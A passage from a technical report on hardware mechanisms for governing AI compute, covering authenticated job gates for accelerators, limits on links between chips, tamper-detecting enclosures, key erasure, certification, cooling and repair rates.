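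Each job is one matrix multiplication and takes 12 register writes. Six of them set the addresses of the inputs, weights and output, three set the matrix sizes, two contain control settings, and the last is the start bit. A write takes 8 bytes, half for the register's address and half for the value, so the whole job takes 96 bytes. It reaches the accelerator like this:

1. A separate authority, which ran on another board in the tests, seals the job with Ascon-AEAD128, a cipher that the US standards institute NIST chose for small devices. The cipher encrypts the 96 bytes and produces a 16-byte tag, which also covers a sequence number. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid tag.
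2. The processor copies the sealed job into the gate and asks it to start. From then on, the gate ignores any attempt to change the job.
3. The gate decrypts the job into a separate quarantine buffer and checks the tag.
4. It checks that the sequence number is higher than any it has accepted since its last reset.
5. It records the new number, which uses up the approval.
6. Only then does it write the 12 values to the accelerator, with the start bit last.

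The quarantine buffer is necessary because ciphers like Ascon produce decrypted data before they finish checking the tag. Recording the sequence number before the first write prevents a job interrupted halfway from being sent again. The interruption would leave the accelerator partly configured but not running, because the start bit would never arrive. Sequence numbers don't have to be consecutive, so software can withhold an approved job, but that job can never run once the gate has accepted a later one.

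Checking each write separately would be simpler, but it would let software combine parts of different approved jobs. El-Hadedy simulated this by joining the beginning of one approved job to the end of another, in 11,000 combinations. With a separate tag on each write, the accelerator ran an unapproved job in 8,000 of them. In the other 3,000, the join came so late that the result was identical to an approved job. Requiring consecutive numbers kept the accelerator from starting, but some of the writes had already reached the registers, which did not happen with WADJET's rule.

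### What the tests and the proof cover

In the hardware tests, El-Hadedy ran SmolLM2, a small language model with 30 layers. Each layer needs seven matrix multiplications, so one pass through the model sends 210 jobs to the gate. In 100 passes, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs. It released none of the 12,600 jobs that El-Hadedy had altered in one place, such as an address or a matrix size, and none of the 2,100 jobs sent a second time. After each of these 14,700 rejections, the gate accepted a fresh approved job, so these attacks did not disable the accelerator.

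These counts come from the gate's own status register, because the processor can't read the accelerator's registers. Some evidence from outside the gate supports them. El-Hadedy compared the accelerator's output with a software calculation for 1,980 approved jobs, and the two matched every time.

El-Hadedy also used automated tools to prove 33 properties of the gate's design. The proof covers every possible sequence of inputs, including events that are hard to produce in a test, such as a write that arrives during the few microseconds when the gate is busy. It shows that the gate writes to the accelerator only after the cipher circuit signals a valid tag and the sequence number passes its check, that the gate never approves the same job twice, and that a job can't change between the check and its release. To test whether the proof would catch faults, El-Hadedy inserted 12 into the design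 one at a time, and the proof failed each time.

The tools treated the cipher circuit as a black box, so the proof doesn't show that the circuit calculates tags correctly. El-Hadedy relies on agreement with NIST's published test values for that. The proof also covers only the design's source code, not the finished layout on the chip. Even so, the proof is much stronger evidence than exists for most enforcement hardware. It was possible because the gate is so simple, and it took about 15 seconds to run.

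### What the gate costs

The gate uses 3,965 of the FPGA's lookup tables (its basic logic elements), which is about 7 per cent of them and roughly three quarters as many as the small accelerator uses. It needs no dedicated memory blocks, which matters because the accelerator uses all 140. A circuit of this size would almost certainly be negligible on an H100.

Starting a sealed job takes about 13 microseconds, compared with 3 for an ordinary job. The processor spends most of the extra time copying the sealed job into the gate, which takes 50 register writes. A pass has 210 jobs, so the gate adds about 2.1 milliseconds per pass. El-Hadedy gives no time for a whole pass, but the median job took 0.72 or 2.09 milliseconds, depending on its type. A pass must therefore keep the accelerator busy for 0.15 to 0.44 seconds, and the gate adds 0.5 to 1.4 per cent to that time.

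The actual delay was longer in the tests. The 10-microsecond figure comes from a separate trial with a fast compiled driver. The tests used Python, and the register writes took 0.89 milliseconds for a sealed job, compared with 0.23 for an ordinary start. That difference alone would add about 0.14 seconds to a pass. El-Hadedy also didn't measure how long the authority took to seal each job and send it over the network, or the delay from a second sealed message that clears the accelerator's "finished" signal after each job. A product could reduce most of these delays, but the authority would have to prepare approvals well before the accelerator needed them.

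### What the gate takes on trust

WADJET assumes that trusted software loads the secret key at startup and locks it in place. It also assumes that nobody untrusted can reset the FPGA, change its clock or load a different configuration. On the Zynq-7020, software on the processor can normally do all three. A reset clears the key and zeroes the sequence register, so reloading the same key would make every old approval valid again. El-Hadedy excludes physical attacks, side channels and induced faults.

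Those assumptions don't hold for an enforcement module, though they could in a product whose maker wants to protect it from a compromised operating system. The accelerator's owner controls the start-up software and can open the case, so the gate would have to be a fixed circuit on the compute die, with a key that the owner never handles and that changes after every reset.

The key also has to be secret, unlike the public keys in Petrie's main licensing design. The small signature checkers that could fit in Petrie's blocks take 9 to 14 milliseconds per check, several times longer than the jobs in El-Hadedy's tests. A fast symmetric cipher avoids the delay, but anyone who extracts its key from the gate can approve jobs for that chip. The designer could use a public key once per session to agree on a new secret, so a stolen key would soon become useless.

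WADJET does not protect the data in memory. It fixes the address from which the accelerator reads its weights, but the owner can put different weights there. El-Hadedy suggests combining WADJET with an existing system that encrypts or isolates data. None of the FPGA systems in El-Hadedy's comparison holds a job back until the whole job has passed the check. Two systems that do, CAGE and StrongBox, rely on trusted software on the processor, which would again have to withstand attacks by the owner.

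### Putting the check inside a GPU

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) instead puts the check inside a modified GPU. Like the Graphcore prototype, which Volos and Vaswani later worked on, it was meant to protect a cloud customer's code and data from whoever controls the server. The paper assumes an attacker who can also touch the hardware but can't open the GPU package.

A GPU receives its work as groups of commands in queues called channels. Its command processor fetches each group and passes it to the circuits that compute or copy data. In Graviton, the command processor creates a secret key for a channel and sends it, encrypted, to the customer's program. The program encrypts and authenticates every group with AES-GCM, using a counter as the nonce. The command processor checks each group before acting on it, and the check fails if a group is missing, repeated or out of order.

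The design leaves the GPU's arithmetic cores and memory controller unchanged. Outsiders can't reprogram a commercial command processor, so the researchers emulated the new functions in software, using an ordinary Nvidia GPU. Their timings for real hardware are therefore estimates. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode now includes secure command submission, so some of the design has since reached products.

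Graviton would let a customer run anything, because the customer holds the key. An enforcement version would have to give the key to the module or to another local authority. It would also have to reject commands sent over ordinary unprotected channels, which Graviton still accepts.

The slowdown depended heavily on how long the kernels ran. In a test that trained a small image classifier, which runs many short kernels, each protected launch took 9.2 microseconds, and isolating the work and checking its commands slowed training and testing by 35 to 41 per cent. Volos and colleagues estimate that a hardware decryption circuit would take about 30 nanoseconds instead of 3 microseconds, reducing this slowdown to 5 to 7 per cent. In a financial calculation with one long kernel per batch, checking the commands added almost no time. Graviton's total slowdown, assuming the faster circuit, was 17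 to 33 per cent, but much of that came from encrypting data, which a module that only gates jobs might not need to do.

### What changes on a data-centre chip

A data-centre GPU can run kernels so short that a 10-microsecond check on each would slow it considerably. The table shows the overhead if the chip waits for each check. The 1-microsecond column is an illustrative target for a circuit built into the GPU, and the times for the H100 and A100 assume both chips run at full speed.

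| Job | Time without a gate | Added by a 10-microsecond check | Added by a 1-microsecond check |
|---|---|---|---|
| WADJET's longer job | 2.09 ms | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices on an H100 | 1.1 ms | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| WADJET's shorter job | 0.72 ms | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| Two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices on an A100 | 55 µs | 18% | 1.8% |
| A very short kernel | 5 µs | 200% | 20% |

A GPU could instead check the next job while the current one is running, which would hide most of the delay as long as enough approved jobs were queued. At 13 microseconds each, even WADJET could process about 77,000 jobs a second. Its gate accepts a new job as soon as it has released the last one, whether or not the accelerator has finished. In the tests, the software waited for each job to finish, but hostile software might not. El-Hadedy leaves a gate that waits for the accelerator to future work.

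Running several jobs at once also causes problems. WADJET has one sequence register, so if two independent programs submit jobs 7 and 8 and job 8 arrives first, the gate will permanently reject job 7. El-Hadedy notes that WADJET would need a separate register for each stream of jobs. Graviton has a counter for each channel, but channels that belong to the same program share a key. If two of them used the same counter value as a nonce, they would repeat a nonce under the same key, which must never happen in AES-GCM. A designer would need to include the channel's identity in the nonce or give every channel its own key.

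A more serious problem is that a GPU job is a program. WADJET's accelerator can only multiply matrices, so the 12 writes define its work completely. The command that launches a GPU kernel instead gives the address of code in memory, and an owner who could replace that code after the approval could run anything. Unprotected memory is a tolerable limitation in WADJET, but it would make a similar gate useless on a GPU. The approval would have to include a hash of the code, and the GPU would have to prevent changes to the code until the kernel finished. Graviton does something close to this by reserving memory that the host can't access and letting the customer's program verify the code stored there.

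Kernels can also contain loops, so one approval might allow a microsecond of work or an hour. With WADJET's fixed format, the authority can calculate the number of operations in each job from the matrix sizes and keep an accurate total as it issues approvals. On a GPU, the authority would need a separate limit on each kernel's running time or operations.

#### The number of approvals

A distant regulator could not approve every kernel individually. An H100 that only multiplied the larger matrices in the table would run 900 kernels a second, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would need 90 million approvals a second. At 128 bytes each, including the tag and nonce, the approvals would total about 11.5 gigabytes a second. At the A100's 18,000 kernels a second, the total would be about 230 gigabytes a second.

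The authority would therefore have to be on the chip or close to it. A regulator could approve a set of rules, and a programmable enforcement module beside the compute die could apply them and seal each job for a small gate on the die. A similar pairing of a simple lock with a larger module would suit licensing. However, an attacker who took over the programmable module could approve any job, no matter how well the gate worked.

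Training repeats the same steps many times, so another option is to approve a whole sequence at once. El-Hadedy describes GR-T, a system that records how a GPU job accesses the hardware, signs the recording, and lets a small trusted program replay it. GR-T allows unlimited replays. An enforcement module could add a limit, such as 10,000 replays, and count down with each one.

### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

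Frontier training depends on fast communication between chips, so a regulator could limit it by restricting those links, without checking individual jobs. RAND's 2024 report proposed a "fixed set", in which the manufacturer or another trusted party assembles chips into a pod. Chips in the pod can exchange data at full speed but have only a slow connection to anything outside. O'Gara and colleagues, who include one of that report's authors, explain that each chip would be authorised to connect only to the others in its pod. A root of trust would protect the list of authorised chips, and the chips would stop working if they detected altered firmware or an extra chip.

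A slow outside connection would still be fast enough for answering users' questions, which take up little data. Repairs are harder to handle, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and any procedure that lets a technician replace a chip might also let an owner add one. O'Gara and colleagues list the secure replacement of broken hardware in a pod as an open question.

A more flexible design uses an adjustable cap on the number of other chips each chip may communicate with. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identities of other chips before exchanging data with them. A regulator sets the cap and can raise it for an owner with permission to run a larger cluster. The chips check the cap periodically and close connections if it falls. An attacker might try to forge the message that raises the cap, so chips would need to authenticate it as carefully as a licence.

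Capping each chip's direct connections would not limit the size of the cluster. In a three-dimensional grid, for example, each chip needs only six neighbours, but the grid can have any number of chips. The modules would have to count every chip that data could reach, including through intermediaries. This would be difficult for equipment that can observe only its own connections, which O'Gara and colleagues say is true of network cards and switches. Cluster-management software has a complete map, but the owner controls it.

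### Forming a cluster with encryption keys

FlexHEG would solve this by controlling which chips can decrypt each other's data. An interlock in each module would encrypt everything the accelerator sends, so an extra cable would be useless to a chip without the right key. Petrie and Aarne describe how the modules would form a cluster:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which, using a unique ID for each device.
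2. Each module reads this list to find the devices that should receive its own accelerator's data.
3. The module obtains their public keys. It can request them from an outside authority, which may refuse or attach limits on time or bandwidth, or look them up in a local table.
4. The module generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to that recipient.
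6. The recipients decrypt the session key. They can also check that the sender had approval to communicate with them.
7. They load the key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

If modules must always query an outside authority in step 3, the authority learns the cluster's layout before any work starts and can reject a cluster that is too large. With a local table, nobody outside receives this information, so the modules themselves would have to store and enforce the size limit. Some network switches perform calculations on the data they carry, such as adding up results from many chips. Petrie and Aarne note that these switches would need their own modules, because otherwise they would receive only encrypted data.

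There is a commercial reason to build much of this hardware. Encrypted links also stop someone with access to the cables from stealing model weights, and O'Gara and colleagues expect confidential computing across several GPUs to need them. The H100 could already encrypt its PCIe traffic, but encrypting NVLink as well would take more hardware.

#### One key per sender

AI accelerators often send the same data to many others, so Petrie and Aarne give each sender one session key that all its recipients share. The sender then has to encrypt the data only once. With a different key for every pair, an accelerator in a rack of 72 might have to encrypt the same data 71 times to send it to all the others.

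The disadvantage is that an attacker who takes over one module gets the session key of every device that sends data to it. The attacker can then read anything those devices send to other recipients and forge messages from them. If all 72 accelerators in the rack communicate with each other, one compromised module exposes all 72 keys. The module could also pass the keys to chips outside the approved cluster.

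Petrie and Aarne suggest a partial remedy, in which each sender occasionally uses its private key to sign a hash of the data it has sent. A recipient that had accepted a forged message would find that the hashes didn't match. This wouldn't stop anyone from reading the data, and it would detect forgery only after the fact. NVLink can carry hundreds of gigabytes per second, so even with a signature every second, the accelerator could have used a lot of false data before the module detected the forgery. The modules would also have to distinguish mismatches caused by forgery from those caused by lost packets.

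### Ways around a link limit

An owner could divide a training run among several approved clusters, each with its own copy of the model. The clusters would work on different data and periodically combine their updates. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry these updates between clusters. Compromising a few devices would be much cheaper than defeating a licence on every chip, so link limits are more vulnerable than licensing to an expensive but possible attack, such as opening one package in a laboratory.

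The owner could also send data through the host processor instead of the direct links between chips. This would slow training, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to the PCIe connection to deter it further. But a limit that makes today's training methods impractical might not affect later ones. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and each update takes 2 bytes per parameter, or 200 gigabytes. Sending an update through a connection limited to 1 gigabyte a second would take 200 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the clusters have to combine their updates after every step, training would take 21 times as long. If they could combine updates every 500 steps instead, it would take only 4 per cent longer.

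O'Gara and colleagues point to progress on such decentralised training and conclude that it would weaken link limits more than it would weaken licensing. A regulator could lower the permitted bandwidth in response, but eventually the limit would interfere with ordinary uses such as loading a new model. Link gating looks most useful for slowing an owner down and giving auditors a reliable record of which chips worked together, but it shouldn't be the only restriction on a large training run.

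### What an approval leaves open

Neither kind of gate can show what the work is for, and neither can a FLOP count. El-Hadedy's authority approves addresses and matrix sizes, and the same multiplication could serve any purpose. In one of El-Hadedy's tests, the accelerator's results went to a program that was updating a language model's weights, and the gate released an approved job just as it did when the model was only producing text. A link gate likewise controls which chips exchange data but doesn't interpret what they send.

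A sequence of jobs gives more information than a single one. During training, a layer that multiplies an *M* × *K* matrix of inputs by a *K* × *N* matrix of weights also needs a multiplication that produces a *K* × *N* matrix of changes to those weights. An authority that noticed many results with the same dimensions as the weights could suspect training. But this pattern doesn't distinguish training if all three dimensions are equal, and an owner could also hide it by dividing the matrices into smaller pieces.

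The authority could instead approve only jobs that belong to a compute graph it has already checked. Petrie and Aarne's static declarations would supply the graph, and a gate like WADJET's would keep the chip to it. Petrie and Aarne also suggest letting developers use the hardware only through a software framework with a limited set of operations. A framework could, for example, require developers to declare a model's size or leave out loops whose length depends on the data. A job gate would make these limits harder to evade, because software that bypassed the framework would have no approvals. Petrie and Aarne think adapting an existing tool such as PyTorch might be easier than building a new one, although PyTorch's code was not written to withstand attack.

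Even an exact graph would not show which data or weights a job uses. The same graph can train a model on medical records or on instructions for making a weapon, and the weights at an approved address may belong to a different model from the one the regulator examined. The module could compare hashes of the weights and data with an approved list, but someone would still have to decide what to put on it.

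## Protecting the module from physical tampering

An owner who can open the hardware could get around the module's restrictions by rewiring it or extracting its keys, without first forging a licence or bypassing a gate. The module's physical protection therefore has to leave evidence of tampering or stop the accelerator before the tampering succeeds.

The security features in today's data-centre chips don't protect against physical tampering. In 2025, researchers with physical access and inexpensive equipment defeated the protection of current trusted execution environments (TEEs). Intel and AMD treat such attacks as outside the scope of their TEEs, and Nvidia doesn't claim that its version withstands sophisticated physical tampering. An enforcement module therefore needs its own physical barrier.

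### Ways to notice tampering

| Technique | What it detects | Battery needed when unplugged? | Speed | Where people have used or tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras | Opening or removal | Not for seals | When someone inspects the seal or footage | Nuclear materials |
| Conductive mesh | A cut or other electrical change in the enclosure wall | Yes | About a millisecond | Small security modules |
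| Radio sensing | Anything that changes reflections inside a metal case | Yes | 2.5 to 7 seconds in a prototype | A two-processor server and a desktop computer |
| Key derived from the enclosure | Damage to the wall, even while the power was off | No | Seconds, at start-up | Covers for circuit boards |

#### Seals and cameras

A seal shows visible damage if someone removes it, but the damage goes unnoticed until an inspector checks. Petrie and Aarne think the seals and round-the-clock cameras used to monitor nuclear materials would be fairly simple to adapt, since data centres already have cameras. But data centre owners run those cameras, so a treaty body would probably want its own.

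Seals aren't perfect either, since attackers could apparently defeat some Cold War designs. Petrie and Aarne argue that defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators would be hard to hide, which is true if inspectors sample enough of them. Seals are therefore a good, cheap way to protect logs against a covert adversary.

#### Conductive meshes

A tamper mesh is a fine pattern of conducting tracks in the enclosure wall. A circuit inside measures the tracks' resistance or capacitance. A tool that penetrates the wall will probably break a track or change the reading, which causes the circuit to erase the keys.

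The best public descriptions of commercial meshes come from researchers who examined them. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues) describes the mesh envelope around IBM's 4765 security card. The envelope has tracks on four layers, at most 300 micrometres apart on the most sensitive one. The layout varies from device to device, so an attacker can't as easily reuse what they learn from one card. Opaque resin covers the mesh, and other sensors detect light inside.

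The battery causes most of the practical problems. The sensors have to run from the day the device leaves the factory, and if the battery runs flat, the device loses its keys. Heat and vibration during shipping can also set off false alarms, so makers typically send these devices by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM's card operates only between 10 and 35 °C. O'Gara and colleagues suggest supplying power throughout shipment, as hauliers do for refrigerated goods. That seems feasible for accelerators worth tens of thousands of dollars each, but it would make long storage awkward.

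#### Radio sensing

A few antennas can monitor a whole case without having to cover every surface, as a mesh does. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) put two antennas inside a metal enclosure and measured how its contents changed the signal between them. The system compares each measurement with a reference taken in a trusted setting and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

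The researchers imitated tampering by having a robot push needles through holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick at a depth of 16 millimetres. Detection was harder in a running server because its fans and changing temperature also affected the signal. The researchers discarded the 30 per cent of frequencies that fluctuated most in normal use. They then ran the system for ten days and report that it reliably detected 1-millimetre needles at a depth of 40 millimetres, although readings with and without a needle still overlapped slightly at times.

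The antennas did not cover the whole server. A needle could enter at 170 positions, but the long test used only 117, mainly because the signal barely reached the others. Accelerators with large metal cold plates could have more of these blind regions. A designer would need to add antennas or make sure those regions contained nothing worth attacking.

One measurement took 250 milliseconds with laboratory equipment, or 700 milliseconds with radio chips costing less than $5 each. The prototype averaged ten measurements for each result, which took 2.5 or 7 seconds. That should be fast enough to detect someone removing a lid, but a mesh would respond to a quick attack much sooner.

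Ten days is also far too short to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the system had raised none, the test would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate was below about 110 a year. A system that destroys an expensive chip when it detects tampering needs much better evidence.

An attacker might also copy the enclosure, work out what signal the detector expects and transmit a false one. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding a panel of 64 small reflectors makes this harder. The detector changes the reflectors' settings, which the attacker doesn't know, so the correct signal is hard to predict.

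The panel could also reduce the radio spectrum the detector needs. The original system used 7 GHz of bandwidth, which could interfere with regulated radio services. In a desktop computer, the detector found a 0.3-millimetre needle at all 250 positions tested when it used the full band, but missed it at 77 per cent of them with a 20 MHz band. With 50 random panel settings, the miss rate at 20 MHz ranged from 36 to 70 per cent. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues found a way to choose better settings without knowing what the attack would look like, but the wide range suggests that each accelerator design would need its own tests.

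A big advantage of radio sensing is that a technician can open the case, replace a part and record a new reference, whereas a mesh is useless once cut open. Someone trustworthy has to supervise the new recording, though, or the owner could tamper with the module and then record the altered case as normal.

#### A key from the enclosure itself

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing differences into a secret. Many chips already use PUFs to make keys, but those PUFs don't protect the hardware around them. An enclosure PUF makes its key from differences in the enclosure's wall, so damaging the wall destroys the key.

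Immler and colleagues built one from standard flexible circuit boards. Their cover, 14 centimetres square, contains a mesh of electrodes, and it works like this:

1. At the factory, a circuit under the cover measures the capacitance between the electrodes and derives a key. It stores "helper data" to correct later measurement errors, then discards the key.
2. Each time the device starts, the circuit checks for broken or joined tracks, repeats the measurements and derives the key again.
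3. The key decrypts the device's other secrets.
4. While the device is running, the circuit monitors the cover and can erase the secrets if it detects an intrusion.

If someone drills through the cover while the power is off, the capacitances change and the device can't recover its key. The device therefore needs no battery and can stay in a distributor's warehouse for as long as necessary. It must still be monitored during operation, because deriving the key can take seconds and an attacker could act in that time. Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers and aimed for physical security comparable to level 3 of FIPS 140-2. They considered only holes at least 300 micrometres wide.

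The cover must be sensitive to a small hole but tolerate ordinary changes in temperature and humidity, which *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls a "dilemma". Error correction makes the device more reliable, but too much could let it recover the key after an attack. Designers want fewer than one failure in a million or even a billion attempts to derive the key, according to *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025). If 100,000 accelerators each restarted once a week, a rate of one in a million would produce about five failures a year, which would be tolerable if the device could try again.

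Maringer and Hiller also calculate how many measurements an enclosure needs. In one practical scenario, 128-bit security requires at least 459 capacitances, each giving a 3-bit value. They show that 1,400 can be enough when an attack destroys 18 per cent of the values, or 36 per cent against a more capable attacker. They prove that an earlier implementation must either leak information about its key through the helper data or be insecure in some other way. Auditors can check designs against these limits. Such definite criteria are rare in this field, where many manufacturers keep their methods secret.

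An enclosure PUF works well for protecting a log's signing key. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it stop the accelerator too, by using it to encrypt firmware that the chip needs to run. They point out that an attacker would need to obtain that firmware only once to use it on every chip, and that a single employee could leak it. It would be better to use the PUF to protect the module's key in the pairing scheme described earlier. Destroying that key would lock the matching compute die, and the chips would share no secret that could leak.

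### Erasing keys or destroying the chip

Once a sensor detects tampering, the module has to act before the attacker can stop it. It also needs stored energy, because the attacker may have disconnected the power. The mildest response is to erase the keys, which commercial security devices have long done. This protects secrets, and it can also disable the accelerator if the chip needs one of those keys to start. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest deleting the calibration values that the chip's external connections depend on.

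The other responses cause permanent damage:

- **Antifuses.** A high voltage permanently joins these tiny connections. If a designer put thousands or millions of them throughout the compute die, setting them could make the chip unusable. The accelerator's designer would have to include them from the start.
- **Excess voltage.** Charged capacitors could release a surge into critical circuits. This doesn't require changes to the compute die, so it may suit existing accelerators.
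- **Reactive material.** A thin layer on the chip could release enough heat to destroy it. Petrie and Aarne call this approach experimental. It would presumably also need approval from fire-safety and transport authorities.

Permanent damage makes false alarms expensive. If accelerators cost $69,000 each and one in a thousand had a false alarm each year, a cluster of 100,000 would lose $6.9 million of hardware annually. That is 0.1 per cent of the cluster's value, which an owner could probably accept. If each enclosure held 72 accelerators and had the same false-alarm rate, the expected loss would be the same, but each false alarm would destroy about $5 million of equipment.

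A much greater danger is that many enclosures could react to the same event. If a cooling system failed, temperature sensors throughout a hall might trigger together, and a saboteur could try to cause this. Temperature alarms should therefore lock the accelerators until an inspector resets them. Destruction should be reserved for strong evidence that someone has breached the enclosure wall.

Petrie and Aarne propose several independent sensors, each able to trigger the response, so that an attacker can't succeed by disabling one. But ten sensors that can each trigger it alone would produce about ten times as many false alarms as one. Requiring any two to detect tampering at the same time would eliminate most of these, and the attacker would still have to disable nine of the ten. This works only if a real intrusion disturbs at least two sensors, so their coverage needs to overlap.

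A destructive response is worth its risks mainly in treaty enforcement. For a regulator checking a company, a lock that an inspector can reset should be enough.

### What level 4 certification shows

FIPS 140-3, which replaced FIPS 140-2, has four security levels. According to Staat and colleagues, devices at level 3 and above must detect physical attacks and erase their secrets. Level 4 devices must also protect against penetration from any direction and handle abnormal temperatures and voltages safely.

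It is unclear which devices hold level 4 under the new standard. IBM's 4770 and 4769 security cards both reached it under the old one, but their certificates expired on 21 September 2026, according to NIST's *Certificate #4558* and sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module*. Expired certificates normally become "historical". NIST says federal agencies should not include such modules in new purchases but can decide whether to keep using them. Private Machines' ENFORCER R2 was awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, which doesn't state the level sought. A designer who needs a currently certified device can check NIST's register for the exact model.

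Private Machines' products are the most relevant precedent because of their size. HashiCorp's partner page, *Private Machines*, describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first "cloud-ready server" certified at level 4 of FIPS 140-2. According to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1*, Private Machines' ENFORCER R1 erases its secrets immediately if someone tampers with the enclosure. This suggests that level 4 protection can surround a whole server, though it doesn't show that the same enclosure could cool several AI accelerators.

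A higher rating does not necessarily mean a stronger physical barrier. Immler and colleagues compared level 3 and level 4 certified versions of HP's Atalla security module. The only apparent difference was that the level 4 version also erased its secrets outside a certain temperature range. Both used a fairly coarse mesh, with tracks 1 millimetre wide and 1 millimetre apart. NIST (2025) states on its certificates that it has performed no reliability test and gives no warranty, so a treaty body would need to run its own tests for false alarms.

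Certification is even less informative about whether a state could unlock thousands of chips. Immler and colleagues explain that evaluators score how much effort an attack takes and accept that some attack will always be possible. A state could spend heavily on breaking the first device and then find a cheap way to repeat the attack. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that the cost of each additional device, *c* in the break-even calculation, is difficult to estimate. No certificate includes this cost. A more useful test would measure how a skilled team's time per device changed as the team worked through 100 identical enclosures.

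The equipment attackers need, including electron microscopes and focused ion beams, is also becoming cheaper, according to O'Gara and colleagues. They suggest that replacing accelerators every two or three years would force attackers to start again. This helps only if the old chips have lost their value by then, and the high rents for Hopper GPUs suggest that chips can stay valuable for longer.

### Getting the heat out

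The enclosures on small security devices don't have to release much heat, but Nvidia's B200 can produce 1,200 watts of it, and the company rates the newer B300 at up to 1,400. Petrie and Aarne describe putting the enclosure wall either between the chip and its cooler or outside both.

A wall between them has to be extremely thin or conduct heat very well. The temperature difference across it is

Δ*T* = *Pd*/(*kA*)

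where *P* is the power, *d* the thickness, *k* the material's thermal conductivity and *A* the area. The values below are illustrative and assume 1,400 watts passing evenly through a layer 0.1 millimetres thick and 16 square centimetres in area, roughly the size of the chip's silicon.

| Material | Conductivity (watts per metre per °C) | Temperature difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plastic film | 0.2 | about 440 °C |
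| Plastic with heat-conducting filler | 5 | about 18 °C |
| Ceramic | 150 | about 0.6 °C |

The flexible plastic meshes used on security cards couldn't go between an accelerator and its cooler. A mesh in a thin ceramic layer might work, but the joints on either side of the layer would add thermal resistance, and nobody appears to have tested one on an accelerator.

Putting the wall outside the cooler avoids this problem but requires openings for air or liquid. For air, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure, with radio sensing to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid, the coolant could circulate entirely inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop through a heat exchanger at the wall. A tool inserted through the pipes would then have to breach the exchanger to enter the enclosure.

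The second option looks better for large systems, which increasingly use liquid cooling anyway, but it would need substantial plumbing. At 1,400 watts each, the 72 chips in a rack would produce about 100 kilowatts of heat. Removing it takes about 2.4 litres of water a second if the water warms by 10 °C. A leak or failed pump inside the enclosure would also be hard to repair without setting off the alarm.

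### How often a sealed rack would need repair

Meta's Llama 3 training run gives a rough idea of how often technicians might need to open an enclosure. Meta's paper counted 419 of the interruptions as unexpected, and about 78 per cent of those were the hardware issues mentioned earlier. With about 16,000 GPUs running for 54 days, the rate was

419 × 0.78 ÷ (16,000 × 54) × 365 ≈ 0.14 per GPU per year.

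A 72-chip enclosure would therefore have about ten hardware interruptions a year, or one every five weeks. Someone would probably have to open it less often than that, because a restart can clear some faults and others occur in cables or switches outside the enclosure. The Llama 3 run used H100s in a different kind of server, so newer racks could be either more reliable or less reliable.

Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that a sealed enclosure can keep working after some fail. Whether this is practical depends on how many interruptions leave a chip permanently unusable. If all of them did, half of the rack's 72 chips would still work after five years, but if one in ten did, the rack would lose about five chips, which spares could easily cover. Meta's figures don't show which estimate is closer to the truth, so a designer needs data on permanent failures before deciding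 to seal a rack.

Spares are easier to use in some networks than others. In Nvidia's NVL72, the GPUs communicate through central switches, so the others can keep working if one fails. Google's TPUs connect to their neighbours in a grid, and Petrie and Aarne note that a single failure makes it harder to route data.

If repairs can't wait, inspectors could supervise them. At the Llama 3 rate, 100,000 accelerators would have about 13,800 hardware interruptions a year, or 38 a day. If each inspector handled 1,000 a year, the rate Shavit assumed for chip inspections, a site would need about 14 inspectors, which is affordable for a cluster worth billions of dollars. Having an inspector available at all hours would be harder, but the site would need one because idle racks are expensive.

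### Chip, board, rack or building

The enclosure's size affects all these problems. The table applies the Llama 3 rate to four sizes, with eight accelerators on a board and 100,000 in a building.

| Enclosure around | Hardware interruptions a year | Accelerators exposed by one breach | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 0.14 | 1 | Technicians can repair everything around it | Heat must pass through or around a very small wall |
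| One board | 1.1 | 8 | Room for sensors, a battery and coolers | Many cable and cooling openings for its size |
| One rack | 10 | 72 | Links between the GPUs stay inside | Frequent repairs and a large surface to protect |
| One building | 13,800 | 100,000 | Uses guards, cameras and existing equipment | Depends on people whom an owner can obstruct |

A chip-sized enclosure makes an attacker repeat the physical work for every accelerator. A manufacturer can also add it early, before anyone can divert the chip. Its disadvantages are heat and the need to encrypt all data leaving the chip, including the heavy NVLink traffic. With an enclosure around a whole rack, NVLink traffic could stay unencrypted, and only the much smaller amount of data leaving the rack would need encryption. A rack enclosure would probably also be quicker to develop, because it could follow standard rack dimensions and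 wouldn't need a new version for every accelerator model.

But a rack 2.2 metres high, 0.6 wide and 1.1 deep has a surface of about 8.8 square metres, around 450 times the area of Immler and colleagues' cover. A fine mesh that size would be expensive and would have many more places for a manufacturing defect. Radio sensing is a more natural choice, perhaps with a mesh around the most sensitive parts.

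Petrie and Aarne mention an entire data centre as the extreme case of an enclosure. Such an enclosure could work well for keeping records, with inspectors at the doors and seals on the racks, but it would do little to enforce a promise about future use, because a government that left a treaty could remove the inspectors and keep the accelerators running.

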